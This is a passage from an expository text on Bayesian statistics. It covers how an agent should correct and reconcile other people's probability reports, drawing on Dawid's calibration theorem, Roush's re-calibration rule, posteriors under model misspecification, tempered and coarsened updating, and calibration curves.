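The shortcut fails even though each corrected number may be right by itself. If the agent hears only "0.6 for the motor", and similar reports from this engineer have been right 55% of the time, 0.55 is a sensible answer. The same can hold for 0.40 and 0.25. But each of these probabilities is conditional on a different piece of information, so the axioms don't require them to add up to 1. The agent's mistake is to adopt all three after hearing the whole report.

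The direct fix is to condition on the whole report. Suppose the agent and the engineer both started with the three causes equally likely, and the agent believes that the engineer counts every piece of evidence twice, perhaps by treating two accounts of one inspection as independent. Counting evidence twice squares its likelihood ratios, so the engineer's 2 to 1 in favour of the motor over the sensor reflects evidence of only about 1.4 to 1. The agent undoes this by taking the square root of each stated probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 after rounding. In this model, the correction to one number depends on the others. The engineer's 0.6 becomes 0.47 here, but it would become 0.55 if the engineer had given the sensor 0.4 and the wiring 0. The proof doesn't cover this rule, because it applies only if each correction depends solely on the number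 being corrected.

A cruder repair is to divide the separately corrected numbers by their sum, 1.20, which gives 0.46, 0.33 and 0.21. These are close to the full model's answers, but they depend on how the agent groups the possible faults, which is arbitrary. If the agent lumps the sensor and the wiring together as "something else", the engineer's numbers are 0.6 and 0.4, and the corrected numbers are 0.55 and 0.45, which already sum to 1. The motor's probability is then 0.55 instead of 0.46, although the engineer's report is the same. With the full model, an agent who has heard all three numbers gives the motor 0.47 however it groups the other faults.

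### Reconciling reports that don't fit together

Sometimes a reporter's numbers are incoherent even before anyone corrects them. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compare this to surveying, where measurement errors usually make the angles and distances contradict plane geometry, and the surveyor adjusts them until they fit. They suppose that a reporter likewise has coherent probabilities but distorts them when putting them into numbers. A coherent investigator then works back from the stated numbers to estimate the underlying probabilities.

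The investigator needs a prior for the events, an opinion about which coherent probabilities the reporter is likely to hold if an event is true or false, and an opinion about how far the stated numbers differ from those probabilities. The investigator can use these to estimate what the reporter really believes (the internal approach) or, like the supra-Bayesian in the previous section, to work out what to believe about the events (the external approach).

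The two approaches can give different answers. In one of the paper's examples, the investigator starts at even odds and expects the reporter's coherent log-odds to average 1 for true claims and −1 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. The reporter's errors in stating those log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the reporter says 0.82, the internal estimate of their coherent probability is 0.80, but the investigator's own probability should be 0.92. The reporter is underconfident, because their reports are stronger evidence than the reporter realizes. The internal approach corrects only the error in stating the belief, not the bias in the belief itself.

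When the errors are independent and similar in size, and the investigator has no strong prior about the reporter's beliefs, reconciliation reduces to least squares, which means choosing the coherent probabilities that require the smallest total squared adjustment. If the possibilities are mutually exclusive and cover every case, the investigator divides the gap between their total and 1 equally among them. For example, one person's probabilities for five categories of cause of their own death totaled only 0.83, so each rises by 0.034. If the errors are instead similar in size on the log-odds scale, probabilities nearer 50% are less precise and are adjusted more. The five increases then range from 0.01 to 0.06.

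An agent could also use least squares to tidy up the engineer's separately corrected numbers.

| Cause | Stated | Each log-odds halved | Then rescaled | Then least squares | Whole report modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Sensor | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Wiring | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

All three repairs remove the sure loss, and in this case they differ little. Only modeling the whole report provides a reason why its answer is right, and that reason depends on the assumption that the engineer counts evidence twice. Least squares has the same weakness as rescaling, since its answer for the motor changes if the agent combines the other causes into one.

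Lindley and colleagues also show how to use inconsistent answers to improve an estimate. Suppose someone puts the chance of an energy crisis in the next decade at 0.7. When asked indirectly, they give 0.5 if new methods of using solar energy appear and 0.8 if they don't, and they consider both cases equally likely, which implies 0.65. If the errors in the numbers are independent, the best combination of the two answers is 0.67, with three times the precision of the original 0.7 (precision is one divided by the variance of the error). If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, which seems more realistic for one person thinking about one subject, precision rises by only 50%. Averaging would not remove an exaggeration common to all the answers.

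The authors accept that it is an idealisation to assume the investigator is coherent when the reporter is not. Without this assumption, someone else would have to reconcile the investigator's opinions, and so on without end. They think it reasonable to suppose that a fallible person can find and fix their own inconsistencies on reflection, perhaps with pencil and paper. In their view, the main practical obstacle is that opinions about the reporter are hard to specify, a problem the supra-Bayesian also faces.

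### What a coherent forecaster believes about their own record

A reporter can also ask whether their own numbers are calibrated. The statistician Philip Dawid proved a theorem about this in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. He considered a forecaster who gives a probability of rain for the following day and learns the outcome before forecasting again. The forecaster makes each forecast by conditioning a single prior over all possible histories on everything known so far.

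Test days can be picked by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome, such as "all days with a forecast between 29% and 31%". If the test days never run out, the forecaster's own prior implies with certainty that the gap between the share of test days with rain and the average forecast for those days will shrink to zero. A coherent forecaster who gets feedback is therefore certain of being calibrated in the long run.

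The proof uses the forecaster's errors, each defined as the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus the forecast. Given everything known the day before, the expected error is zero, because the forecast is by definition the expected outcome. Errors on different days are therefore uncorrelated, and each has a variance of at most 1/4. After n test days, the average error has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is half a percentage point after 10,000 days.

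To show that the average error converges to zero with probability 1, Dawid divided the nth error by n and summed the results. The variance of this sum never exceeds ¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41. A sum of such errors with bounded variance converges with probability 1, and a standard lemma then implies that the average error goes to zero.

The forecaster remains certain however badly their past forecasts have turned out. Suppose that each day they name a temperature that they think the next day's maximum is equally likely to fall above or below, and the maximum is above it on 80 of the first 100 days. By their own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more was less than one in a billion. They still regard the next figure as an even bet, because they chose it to be one. They may have raised it after learning from their misses, so it already includes whatever they learned.

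This is why Dawid concludes that recalibrating one's own forecasts is incoherent when they are made with feedback. A forecaster who says 30% has already conditioned on the record. If they then use the same record to change the 30% to 20%, they are assigning two probabilities to the same event on the same information.

Without feedback, however, a coherent person can be certain that they are miscalibrated. Suppose someone answers 1,000 quiz questions and is 80% sure of each answer, but thinks it equally likely that they are right 70% or 90% of the time at that level of confidence. They are then certain that their calibration will turn out to be off. They also don't consider their answers independent. If a marked sample of 100 answers contains 70 correct ones, they should lower their confidence in the rest to about 70%. This recalibration is coherent because they gave the 80% before they saw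 the marks. Had they considered the answers independent, they would have been almost certain of getting about 800 right, and they would have learned nothing about the rest from the sample.

### What the theorem means for an agent

Dawid's theorem allows a coherent reporter to have a bad record. The reporter may simply have started from a poor prior, like Kadane's odd-and-even forecaster. The theorem also allows an agent to recalibrate someone else's numbers. The reporter's certainty of being calibrated holds only under the reporter's own prior, and the agent's prior can allow for any calibration curve. Dawid set aside the question of how to use other people's forecasts, but his theorem does apply to the agent's own conclusions. If the agent conditions on each report and then sees the outcome, it must expect its final probabilities to be calibrated even when the reports are not.

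Dawid thought his theorem was a problem for coherence itself. He was attracted to a version of what Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which says that nobody should assign zero probability to something that might realistically happen. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, but a coherent forecaster with feedback assigns zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run. Dawid advised treating one's own prior like a statistical system for medical diagnosis, which one uses while it works and modifies or replaces when it clearly fails. He admitted that changing one's prior in this way is incoherent and not guaranteed to improve forecasts.

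He left open whether some coherent prior would let a forecaster monitor their own record and never become miscalibrated. Oakes (1985) proved that no such prior exists. If it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, for example, every low forecast is followed by rain and every high one by a dry day, so no forecasting method can be calibrated. Real weather doesn't behave like this, but the example shows that no method can guarantee calibration on every possible sequence.

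Kadane accepts the theorem but disputes Dawid's interpretation of it. To have the prior that the theorem assumes, a forecaster would need to anticipate every future observation and discovery, decide in advance how to respond to each one, and never forget anything. Kadane considers this beyond human ability. He thinks someone who did have such a prior could reasonably believe that they would eventually learn everything about tomorrow's rain except irreducible chance. He also points out that no finite run of forecasts can contradict a belief about an infinite run.

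This reply is convincing for human reporters. Their stated probabilities only approximate those a full prior would give, so a bad record can reveal something they left out, and they can correct the omission while still aiming for coherence. The reply is less helpful for an ideal forecaster whose prior rules out the pattern that is occurring. Dawid also identified a case in which forecasts become calibrated in fact as well as in the forecaster's opinion. This happens, under mild conditions, if the true process is among the models the forecaster considers and the data can distinguish it from the others.

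*The calibration question* (1984) argues that the frequency approached over an infinite sequence has no bearing on how to evaluate any event's probability. It proposes instead to treat calibration as a property of a person's entire body of opinion, and shows that every coherent body of opinion is then well calibrated. This definition removes the conflict that worried Dawid, but it is little help in interpreting a doctor's "90%". A doctor who is right 60% of the time when reporting 90% could satisfy it just as well as one who is right 90% of the time.

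Simon French's article *Calibration and the Expert Problem* (1986) considers a decision-maker who asks an expert for the probability of a single event. It suggests that calibration, and the related idea of refinement, have no useful definition independent of the decision-maker. The agent in the previous section, who has a laboratory result that the doctor hasn't seen, illustrates how this could be true. Suppose the doctor reports "90%" for 100 patients, and 90 of them have pneumonia: 69 of the 70 who tested positive and 21 of the 30 who tested negative. For a patient who tested negative, this agent should read "90%" as 70%, while an agent without the test results should take it at face value.

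Both agents can still agree on how often the doctor was right, so the calibration curve doesn't depend on who looks at it. But which past cases are comparable to the present one does depend on the agent. Lindley and colleagues report a related suggestion from French that if a listener and an expert have tended to agree, the report the listener expects may depend on the listener's own opinion. A single description of the expert might then not serve every listener. They respond that the model already allows for part of this dependence, since a good expert's opinions will tend to match those of a well-informed listener.

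### Correcting one's own confidence

People sometimes get new evidence about their own reliability. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, gives the example of a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to fly fifty miles further than planned, then notices that she is at 10,500 feet. Above 10,000 feet, a lack of oxygen (hypoxia) can impair thinking, and people rarely notice when it begins. How much confidence should she keep in her calculation?

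Roush's answer treats one's own confidence as one would treat another reporter's. Let x be the pilot's confidence in a claim q, and let y be the objective probability that q is true when she has that confidence. In other words, y is the height of her calibration curve at x. Roush's rule, which she calls Cal, is

P(q | my confidence in q is x, and the objective probability of q given that confidence is y) = y

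A second rule, Re-Cal, turns this into an update in which a person who learns y replaces x with y. Someone who is 90% sure and learns that this confidence corresponds to an objective probability of 60% should become 60% sure. The original confidence still matters because it determines which point on the curve to read.

Roush derives Cal from David Lewis's Principal Principle, under which a person who knows the objective chance of an event, and nothing else relevant, should adopt that chance as their own probability. Someone who thinks "my confidence in q is x" and "when my confidence in q is x, the objective probability of q is y" seems entitled to conclude that the objective probability of q is y. By the Principal Principle, they should then believe q to degree y.

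Roush admits in a footnote that the two premises don't imply the conclusion unless it is also objectively probable that the person's confidence is x. To avoid this gap, she appeals to a variant of the principle that deals with conditional chances. Under this variant, if B is true and q has a chance of y given B, one should believe q to degree y. Cal follows when B is "my confidence in q is x".

This variant also requires that the person have no other relevant information, which is a demanding condition. Suppose the pilot is sometimes 99% sure after a careful calculation and sometimes 99% sure after a quick glance at the gauge. Her calibration curve at 99% averages over both cases, so it gives the wrong correction if she knows which method she used. Roush recognises that reliability depends on the method and expects people to take this into account when they estimate the curve.

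The pilot doesn't know her calibration curve at this altitude, or even whether she has hypoxia. For such cases, Roush adapts Jeffrey conditioning:

new confidence = P(reliable) × x + P(off) × P(q if off)

"Reliable" here means the objective probability matches x, and "off" means it doesn't. Roush supposes that half of all people at this altitude get hypoxia and that the pilot began 99% sure. If the pilot has no idea which way she would err, she might consider every objective probability from 0 to 1 equally likely when she is off, which averages 50%. Her new confidence is then 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 74.5%. If her chance of being off were 70%, it would be about 65%.

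The result depends heavily on the last term. If pilots who have muddled their calculations still have enough fuel nine times in ten, the same formula gives 94.5%. Roush allows for this kind of information and uses it to explain when to ignore a confident friend. If a dinner companion says that each person's share of an ordinary bill is $500, the figure is so implausible that the companion is almost certainly wrong, however sure they are.

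The pilot calculation needs a small repair to be an instance of Jeffrey conditioning. The pilot is 99% sure that she has enough fuel, both overall and if she is unimpaired. The axioms then require her to be 99% sure if she is impaired, unless she gave impairment a probability of zero before she saw the altimeter. Suppose instead that she initially thought there was a 1% chance that she was impaired, and a 50% chance of having enough fuel if so. Her overall confidence of 99% then implies that she was 99.5% sure if unimpaired. When the altimeter raises the chance of impairment to 50%, her confidence falls to 75%, almost the same as Roush's figure. In this version, the pilot has a joint prior over the claim and her own condition, just as an agent has one over a claim and a doctor's habits.

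Dawid's argument against recalibrating one's own forecasts does not undermine this version, provided that the altimeter reading is new information. It is new here because the pilot did the calculation before she thought about hypoxia. If she had already lowered her confidence because of the altitude, applying the rule would count the same evidence twice. Roush's rule therefore suits new information about one's reliability, but not routine use on opinions that already reflect one's record.

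Another published objection concerns the calibration score, which measures how far a calibration curve is from the diagonal. Teddy Seidenfeld argued against this score in 1985. According to Roush, the problem is that a forecaster can improve it by being less informative. Forecaster A in the first section, who said "50%" every morning, is an extreme case. Roush replies that her rule isn't meant to improve the score. The person conditions on the height of the curve at their own level of confidence, and this determines a unique new confidence.

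The proof about three-way reports is harder to avoid. If the pilot gave probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three explanations for a warning light and corrected each with the same curve, her new probabilities would generally not add up to 1. Roush's definition avoids this in principle, because each person has a separate curve for each proposition. But nobody has a record of their past performance on a single fuel calculation. To estimate the curve, the pilot would have to pool her results on many different claims. If she then applied the pooled curve to several related claims, she would need a joint model of them to keep her corrected beliefs consistent.

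## What goes wrong when the model of the reporter is false

An agent can condition correctly on every report and still grow more certain of something false. This happens under misspecification, when the true reporter model is not among those the agent considers possible. More data often doesn't help, and in the simplest case each new report makes the error larger.

### Five reports taken at face value

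Suppose five people independently answer a question with two possible answers. All five choose the same answer and say they are 90% sure, but people who say this are right only 70% of the time. An agent that starts at even odds should multiply its odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, for each report, but it will multiply them by 9 if it takes the reports literally.

| Reports | Warranted odds | Literal odds | Error in log-odds |
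|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 5.4 to 1 | 81 to 1 | 2.70 |
| 5 | 69 to 1 | 59,049 to 1 | 6.75 |
| 10 | 4,784 to 1 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 13.50 |

Each report should add 0.85 to the log-odds, but the literal agent adds 2.20. The error of 1.35 is the same every time, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of reports. After five reports, the odds are too high by a factor of about 850.

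As probabilities, the two answers are 98.6% and 99.998%. This small difference is enough to make the literal agent risk $10,000 to win $1, a bet that would lose it more than $140 on average.

The literal agent does at least favour the same answer as a well-informed one, since both side with the majority. If five such people answer many questions and sometimes disagree, the majority is right 84% of the time, while the literal agent's average confidence in it is 96%. (If the five share sources, even the warranted odds in the table are too high, as a later section explains.)

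The agent would not discover its mistake by asking more people. Suppose 1,000 people answer and split 700 to 300. If each person had a 90% chance of being right, the chance of 300 or more wrong answers would be less than one in 10^66. The agent still attributes the split to bad luck, because its prior allows no other explanation, and it expects nine in ten of the next people to choose the majority's answer. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, identify this as a general flaw in models whose agents are certain how signals relate to the truth. In one of their examples, inspectors look for radioactive residue as evidence of a secret weapons programme. Residue at three sites would be very strong evidence, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest that the detector was responding to something else. An agent can reach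 that second conclusion only if its prior gave some probability to a faulty detector.

### The nearest wrong model wins

Suppose an agent considers two models of a reporter and learns whether each claim was true. Claims that the reporter puts at 90% are actually true 70% of the time. Under one model they are true 90% of the time, and under the other 60%. The agent starts out considering the two models equally likely.

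Each true claim favours the first candidate by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1. Each false claim favours the second by 0.4/0.1, or 4 to 1. In a typical run of ten outcomes, seven claims are true and three are false, so the odds move towards the second candidate by a factor of 4³/1.5⁷, or 3.7. After 100 such outcomes, the odds are about 540,000 to 1, and the agent is almost certain that the reporter is right 60% of the time, although the true rate is 70%.

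The agent could have predicted the correct 70% by giving the first candidate a weight of one-third and the second a weight of two-thirds. But Bayes' rule treats the candidates as rival explanations of the whole record, only one of which can be true, so the weights keep moving past these values.

The expected log-likelihood per outcome determines which candidate wins. For a candidate with accuracy q it is

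0.7 × ln q + 0.3 × ln(1−q)

This is about −0.76 for the candidate at 0.9 and −0.63 for the one at 0.6. By the law of large numbers, the log-odds in favor of 0.6 after n outcomes are about 0.13n plus a fixed contribution from the prior, so they grow without limit as n increases.

The true accuracy of 0.7 would score −0.61, the highest possible value. The amount by which a candidate falls short of this is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If the true probabilities of the outcomes are p and the candidate's are q, then

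divergence = Σ p × ln(p/q)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. The divergence is zero if the candidate's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. Here it is 0.15 for the candidate at 0.9 and 0.02 for the one at 0.6.

The nearest candidate in this sense is not always the nearest in percentage points. Suppose the candidate at 0.6 is replaced by one at 0.45, which is further from the truth than 0.9 is. Its expected log-likelihood is −0.74, still higher than that of the candidate at 0.9, and after 500 outcomes the odds in its favour are almost 500,000 to 1. The agent then treats a report of "90%" as evidence against a claim, although the candidate at 0.9 correctly treats it as evidence for the claim. The candidate at 0.9 loses because it gives errors a probability of only 10% when they occur 30% of the time, and each outcome that was given a low probability reduces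 the log-likelihood sharply.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed generally that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to the candidates with the smallest divergence from the true distribution. If several tie, the posterior may never settle. Suppose a reporter is right half the time, but the agent considers only accuracies of 30% and 70%. Each outcome then multiplies or divides the odds between them by 7/3 with equal probability, so the agent swings forever between near-certainty in one false candidate and near-certainty in the other.

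*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to very large sets of candidates, such as all smooth curves. It showed that the posterior concentrates near the candidate with the smallest divergence if the prior puts enough probability close to that candidate and the set is not too complex. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples showing that some such extra assumptions are necessary.

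The conditions can fail in problems that look ordinary. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data in which about half the points scattered around a flat line and the rest lay exactly on it. Their models assumed the same amount of scatter everywhere. The flat line had the smallest divergence and a substantial prior probability, but as data accumulated, the posterior moved to increasingly complicated curves that predicted badly. They note that it is still unclear whether this happens with real data.

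A false model can also make the agent too sure of a correct estimate. Suppose a clerk enters every outcome twice, so a record of 100 entries contains only 50 independent outcomes. The agent's estimate of the reporter's accuracy is right on average, but its 95% intervals contain the true value only about 83% of the time.

### Wider model sets and predictive checks

The direct remedy is to consider more models of the reporter. An agent that starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and then finds that 70 of 100 claims are true, estimates the reporter's accuracy at 70%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points.

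Even a small prior probability for the wider set eventually lets the agent correct a false model of the reporter. Suppose the agent gives 1% to "any accuracy is equally likely" and splits the rest evenly between accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6. After 100 outcomes, 70 of them true, the wider hypothesis still has a probability of only 2%. After 1,000 outcomes in the same proportion, the odds in its favour are more than a million to one.

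A wide set of models can still omit something important. Suppose half of the reporter's "90%" claims are about medicine, where 85% are true, and half are about law, where 55% are true. An agent whose models all assign a single accuracy to these claims will settle on 70%. That is right for a claim drawn at random from the mix, but wrong whenever the agent knows the claim's subject. Allowing for every such difference would require far more data. Even when the set contains the true model, the agent may be unable to identify it without observing outcomes, as a later section discusses.

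The posterior only compares candidates with one another, so the agent needs another way to find out whether all of them are bad. A posterior predictive check compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. The agent picks a test quantity, such as the number of true claims, and works out how often its value would be more extreme in the simulated data than in the real data. This frequency is the "posterior predictive p-value", and according to *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024), a value close to 0 or 1 indicates a poor fit.

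The agent that is almost certain of 60% should expect about 60 true claims in 100. If the model were right, the chance of 70 or more would be 2.5%, and the chance of 700 or more in 1,000 would be less than one in a billion. So more data makes the agent surer of the wrong candidate, but also makes the misfit easier to detect if the agent checks for it.

The agent that takes reports literally can check its model without knowing any outcomes, by measuring how often reporters agree. If two people each have an independent 90% chance of being right on a two-choice question, they should agree 82% of the time. If the chance is really 70%, they should agree only 58% of the time, and 100 questions are enough to show the difference. This check would miss errors that the reporters share, because people who make the same mistakes also agree.

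A check can detect misfit only in what it measures. For the reporter on medicine and law, counting true claims by subject would reveal misfit that a total count would not. A failed check may also give little guidance on how to build a better model, as *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) notes.

Covington and Miller (2025), in *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks*, developed a method for finding which part of a model is wrong. They rewrite all the random elements of the prior and likelihood as independent numbers that should be uniform between 0 and 1 if the model is right. The analyst can then test any group of these numbers, such as those for one subject area, for patterns that shouldn't be there.

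Replacing a model set after it fails a check is not conditioning, so it can be criticized as incoherent, as can Dawid's advice to replace a failing prior. For a real agent, this seems a minor problem compared with keeping a model that makes the observed data almost impossible.

### Giving the evidence less weight

Sometimes an agent knows that its model overstates the evidence but can't build a better one. It can then temper the likelihood by raising it to a power η, usually between 0 and 1:

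posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^η

On the log-odds scale, the agent multiplies the evidence from each report by η, which statisticians call the learning rate. At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the agent ignores the data.

In the five-report example, a report should count for 2.33 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, so the agent needs 9^η = 2.33, which gives η = 0.85/2.20, or about 0.39. Five agreeing reports then give odds of 69 to 1, and the odds are also correct for any other split of answers.

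Tempering can also exactly correct a model of numerical estimates. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) describes measurements that follow a bell curve with a larger standard deviation than the model assumes. If the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, an exponent of 1/4 fully corrects the model.

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, offer a more general justification for updates of this kind. An agent may not trust any likelihood but still know what kind of error it wants to avoid. It can then update by

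posterior ∝ prior × exp(−w × total loss)

where the loss measures how badly each candidate predicted the data, and w sets the weight of the data against the prior. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this is tempering with w as the exponent, and w = 1 gives Bayes' rule.

The choice of loss can change which candidate the agent settles on. When the truth is 0.7, the earlier candidates at 0.9 and 0.45 have expected losses of 0.25 and 0.2725 under the squared error of the Brier score, so the agent now settles on 0.9. But squared error has no natural scale relative to the prior, so the odds depend on the loss's weight, w. After 100 outcomes, the odds for 0.9 are about 9 to 1 if w = 1 and about 6 billion to 1 if w = 10. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that the weight needs calibrating, because the agent must be prepared to bet at the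 resulting odds.

Tempering also exposes an agent to the Dutch book described in the previous section if the agent's prior really implies the untempered answer. The natural defence is that the agent doesn't believe its model and uses it only as a rough tool.

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, have a better answer. They suppose that ideal data would follow the model, but that the agent sees a slightly corrupted version. The agent should then condition on the ideal data being close to the observed data, instead of identical to them. If closeness means a Kullback–Leibler divergence below some unknown threshold, which the agent expects to average 1/α, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with

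η = 1/(1 + n/α)

where n is the number of observations. The exponent falls as data accumulate, so the data never count for more than α observations.

In their example, experimenters test whether an outcome has a probability of exactly 50%, when errors in the data might shift the observed share by about two percentage points. This tolerance corresponds to α = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. Suppose the share is 51% in 100,000 trials and the two hypotheses began equally likely. Ordinary conditioning reduces the probability of the 50% hypothesis to about one in two million, while its coarsened posterior probability is 96%. If the share is 56%, well outside the tolerance, coarsening also leads to rejection, with a posterior probability of 0.4%. If the data are cleaner than expected, however, the agent remains more uncertain than necessary.

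### What tempering cannot fix

Tempering can't correct a bias in direction, because a positive exponent never changes the sign of the log-odds. For the doctor with the reversed scale, tempering still leaves "10%" as evidence against pneumonia. The best exponent for that doctor is zero, which discards the information in the reports.

A constant shift causes the same problem. Suppose a cautious doctor quadruples the odds of disease before stating them, so a private 50% becomes "80%" and a private 20% becomes "50%". If the private numbers are calibrated and half of the doctor's patients are ill, the agent should treat "80%" as no evidence and "50%" as evidence of 4 to 1 against disease. Instead, it will treat "80%" as evidence for disease with any exponent above zero, and "50%" as no evidence whatever the exponent.

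A fixed exponent also does not stop the agent from settling on a wrong candidate; it only slows the agent down. With an exponent of 0.39, the agent choosing between accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 reaches odds of about 170 to 1 for 0.6 after 100 outcomes, and passes 540,000 to 1 after about 260. Coarsening does limit the odds, which would level off at about 3.7 to 1 with α = 10.

### Choosing the exponent

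The exponent of 0.39 depended on knowing that such people are right 70% of the time. An agent without this knowledge might try to learn the exponent along with everything else by giving it a prior. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, explain that this is not justified. One problem is that the probability of any particular sequence of outcomes is less than 1, so a smaller exponent always makes it larger, and the agent would conclude that the best exponent is zero. Grünwald and van Ommen tried a version for regression that avoids this problem and found that it corrected far too little.

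Lee and colleagues instead choose the exponent with held-out data, which the agent has not used in the update. Suppose 70 of 100 held-out reports of "90%" were right. An exponent of η turns 90% into 9^η/(1 + 9^η), and the held-out outcomes are most likely when this equals 70%, which again gives η = 0.39. The best exponent also depends on the purpose. Lee and colleagues define one criterion for predicting new observations and another for estimating the parameter of the nearest model.

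Wu and Martin compared four other rules for choosing the exponent by how often their nominal 95% intervals contained the quantity of interest. SafeBayes, from Grünwald and van Ommen, predicts each observation from the earlier ones and picks the exponent with the lowest total loss. Two others match the information or spread of the posterior to a reference value. The fourth repeatedly resamples the data and adjusts the exponent until the intervals have the right coverage.

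All four rules for choosing the exponent worked well when the model was only slightly wrong. When the noise in a regression varied strongly with one of the predictors, only the resampling rule kept its coverage near 95%. In a medical example, which estimated how much a measurement must improve before patients feel better, all four rules did badly once the model was seriously wrong. Replacing the model of the patients' responses with a loss for that threshold restored 95% coverage under the resampling rule.

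The choice of exponent may hardly matter for prediction. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that once a posterior has concentrated, all exponents in a fixed positive range give nearly the same predictions, whether or not the model is true. At that point, searching for the best exponent is futile, and tempering cannot correct miscalibration that comes from a false model. The exponent can still matter in small samples, and it matters in the five-report problem, where the agent wants to know whether one claim is true and has only a few reports about it.

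*Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (Zafar and Nicholls, 2024) proposes a simpler rule of using the smallest exponent that passes a predictive check, and reports promising results on a complex model of how word meanings change. However, *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (Le, 2026) proves that the rule fails for standard linear models with normally distributed noise and uninformative priors. If the amount of noise is known, the check gives the same p-value for every exponent. If it is unknown, the p-value depends on the exponent, the sample size and the number of coefficients, but not on the data, so the choice is fixed before anyone collects them. The rule typically picks the smallest exponent available. In Le's simulations, the resulting 90% intervals contained 97% to 99% of new observations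 and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those obtained using held-out data.

Held-out data therefore seem to be the safest way to choose the exponent at present. But an agent with enough outcomes to choose an exponent for a reporter can also estimate the reporter's calibration curve, which can correct bias in direction as well as in strength. Tempering is most useful when the agent has good reason to think its model overstates the evidence but has too few outcomes to work out how.

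## Correcting one reporter from a record of outcomes

An agent that knows how a reporter's earlier claims turned out can estimate how often the reporter is right at a given stated confidence. Suppose a reporter has said "90%" ten times. The agent gives a probability of 0.8 to a model in which the reporter is calibrated, and 0.2 to a model in which claims the reporter puts at 90% are true only 60% of the time. Six of the ten claims turn out to be true.

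The probability of this record is 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴ under the first model and 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴ under the second, which is about 22 times as large. The odds in favour of the second model therefore rise from 0.25 to 5.6, a probability of 0.85. The agent doesn't have to choose a model before it interprets the next "90%". It averages the two answers:

0.85 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65

If nine of the ten claims had been true, the probability of the second model would have fallen from 20% to 2.5%. In either case, an agent that has its own evidence about the next claim still has to combine that evidence with the result.

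Two candidates are too few, since the true rate may match neither. They also don't help the agent interpret a report of "80%". The agent could estimate a separate accuracy for every number the reporter uses, but most numbers would have too few claims. Grouping the numbers can mix claims that don't belong together, as Budescu and Johnson point out in *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments* (2011). A curve with only a few parameters avoids some of these problems, because every report then helps to interpret all the others.

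### A curve with a slope and an intercept

The most common choice is a straight line on the log-odds scale, known as the linear-in-log-odds curve:

log-odds of c(p) = γ × log-odds of p + τ

Here p is the stated probability and c(p) is the corrected one. To get the corrected odds, the agent raises the stated odds to the power γ and multiplies the result by δ = e^τ. The table shows the effect of each step.

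| Stated | Slope 0.5 only | Odds halved only (τ = −0.69) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 82% | 60% |
| 70% | 60% | 54% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 20% |
| 10% | 25% | 5% | 14% |

A slope below 1 corrects reports that are too extreme, and a slope above 1 corrects reports that are too cautious. A slope of zero means the reports carry no information. The intercept corrects a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate how likely claims are.

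Tempering, from the previous section, adjusts only the slope and keeps it positive. With an intercept, the agent can also correct the cautious doctor who quadruples the odds of disease (γ = 1, δ = 1/4). A slope of −1 corrects the doctor whose scale is reversed.

The supra-Bayesian agent's bell-curve model produces the same kind of line. In that example, a report with log-odds x had a log-likelihood ratio of 0.59 × (x − 1), so the slope is 0.59 and, if half the claims are true, the intercept is −0.59. The agent can estimate both from a record, either by measuring the average and spread of the stated log-odds separately for true and false claims or by fitting the line directly.

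The intercept depends on how common true claims were in the record. An agent whose prior differs from this base rate should subtract the base rate's log-odds from the intercept and add its own prior log-odds, leaving the slope unchanged. According to *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), Dennis Lindley interpreted this slope as a calibration coefficient in 1982. The paper includes the agent's prior in the correction in the same way.

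With an intercept of zero, the formula becomes Karmarkar's equation, named after the author of a 1978 paper:

c(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)

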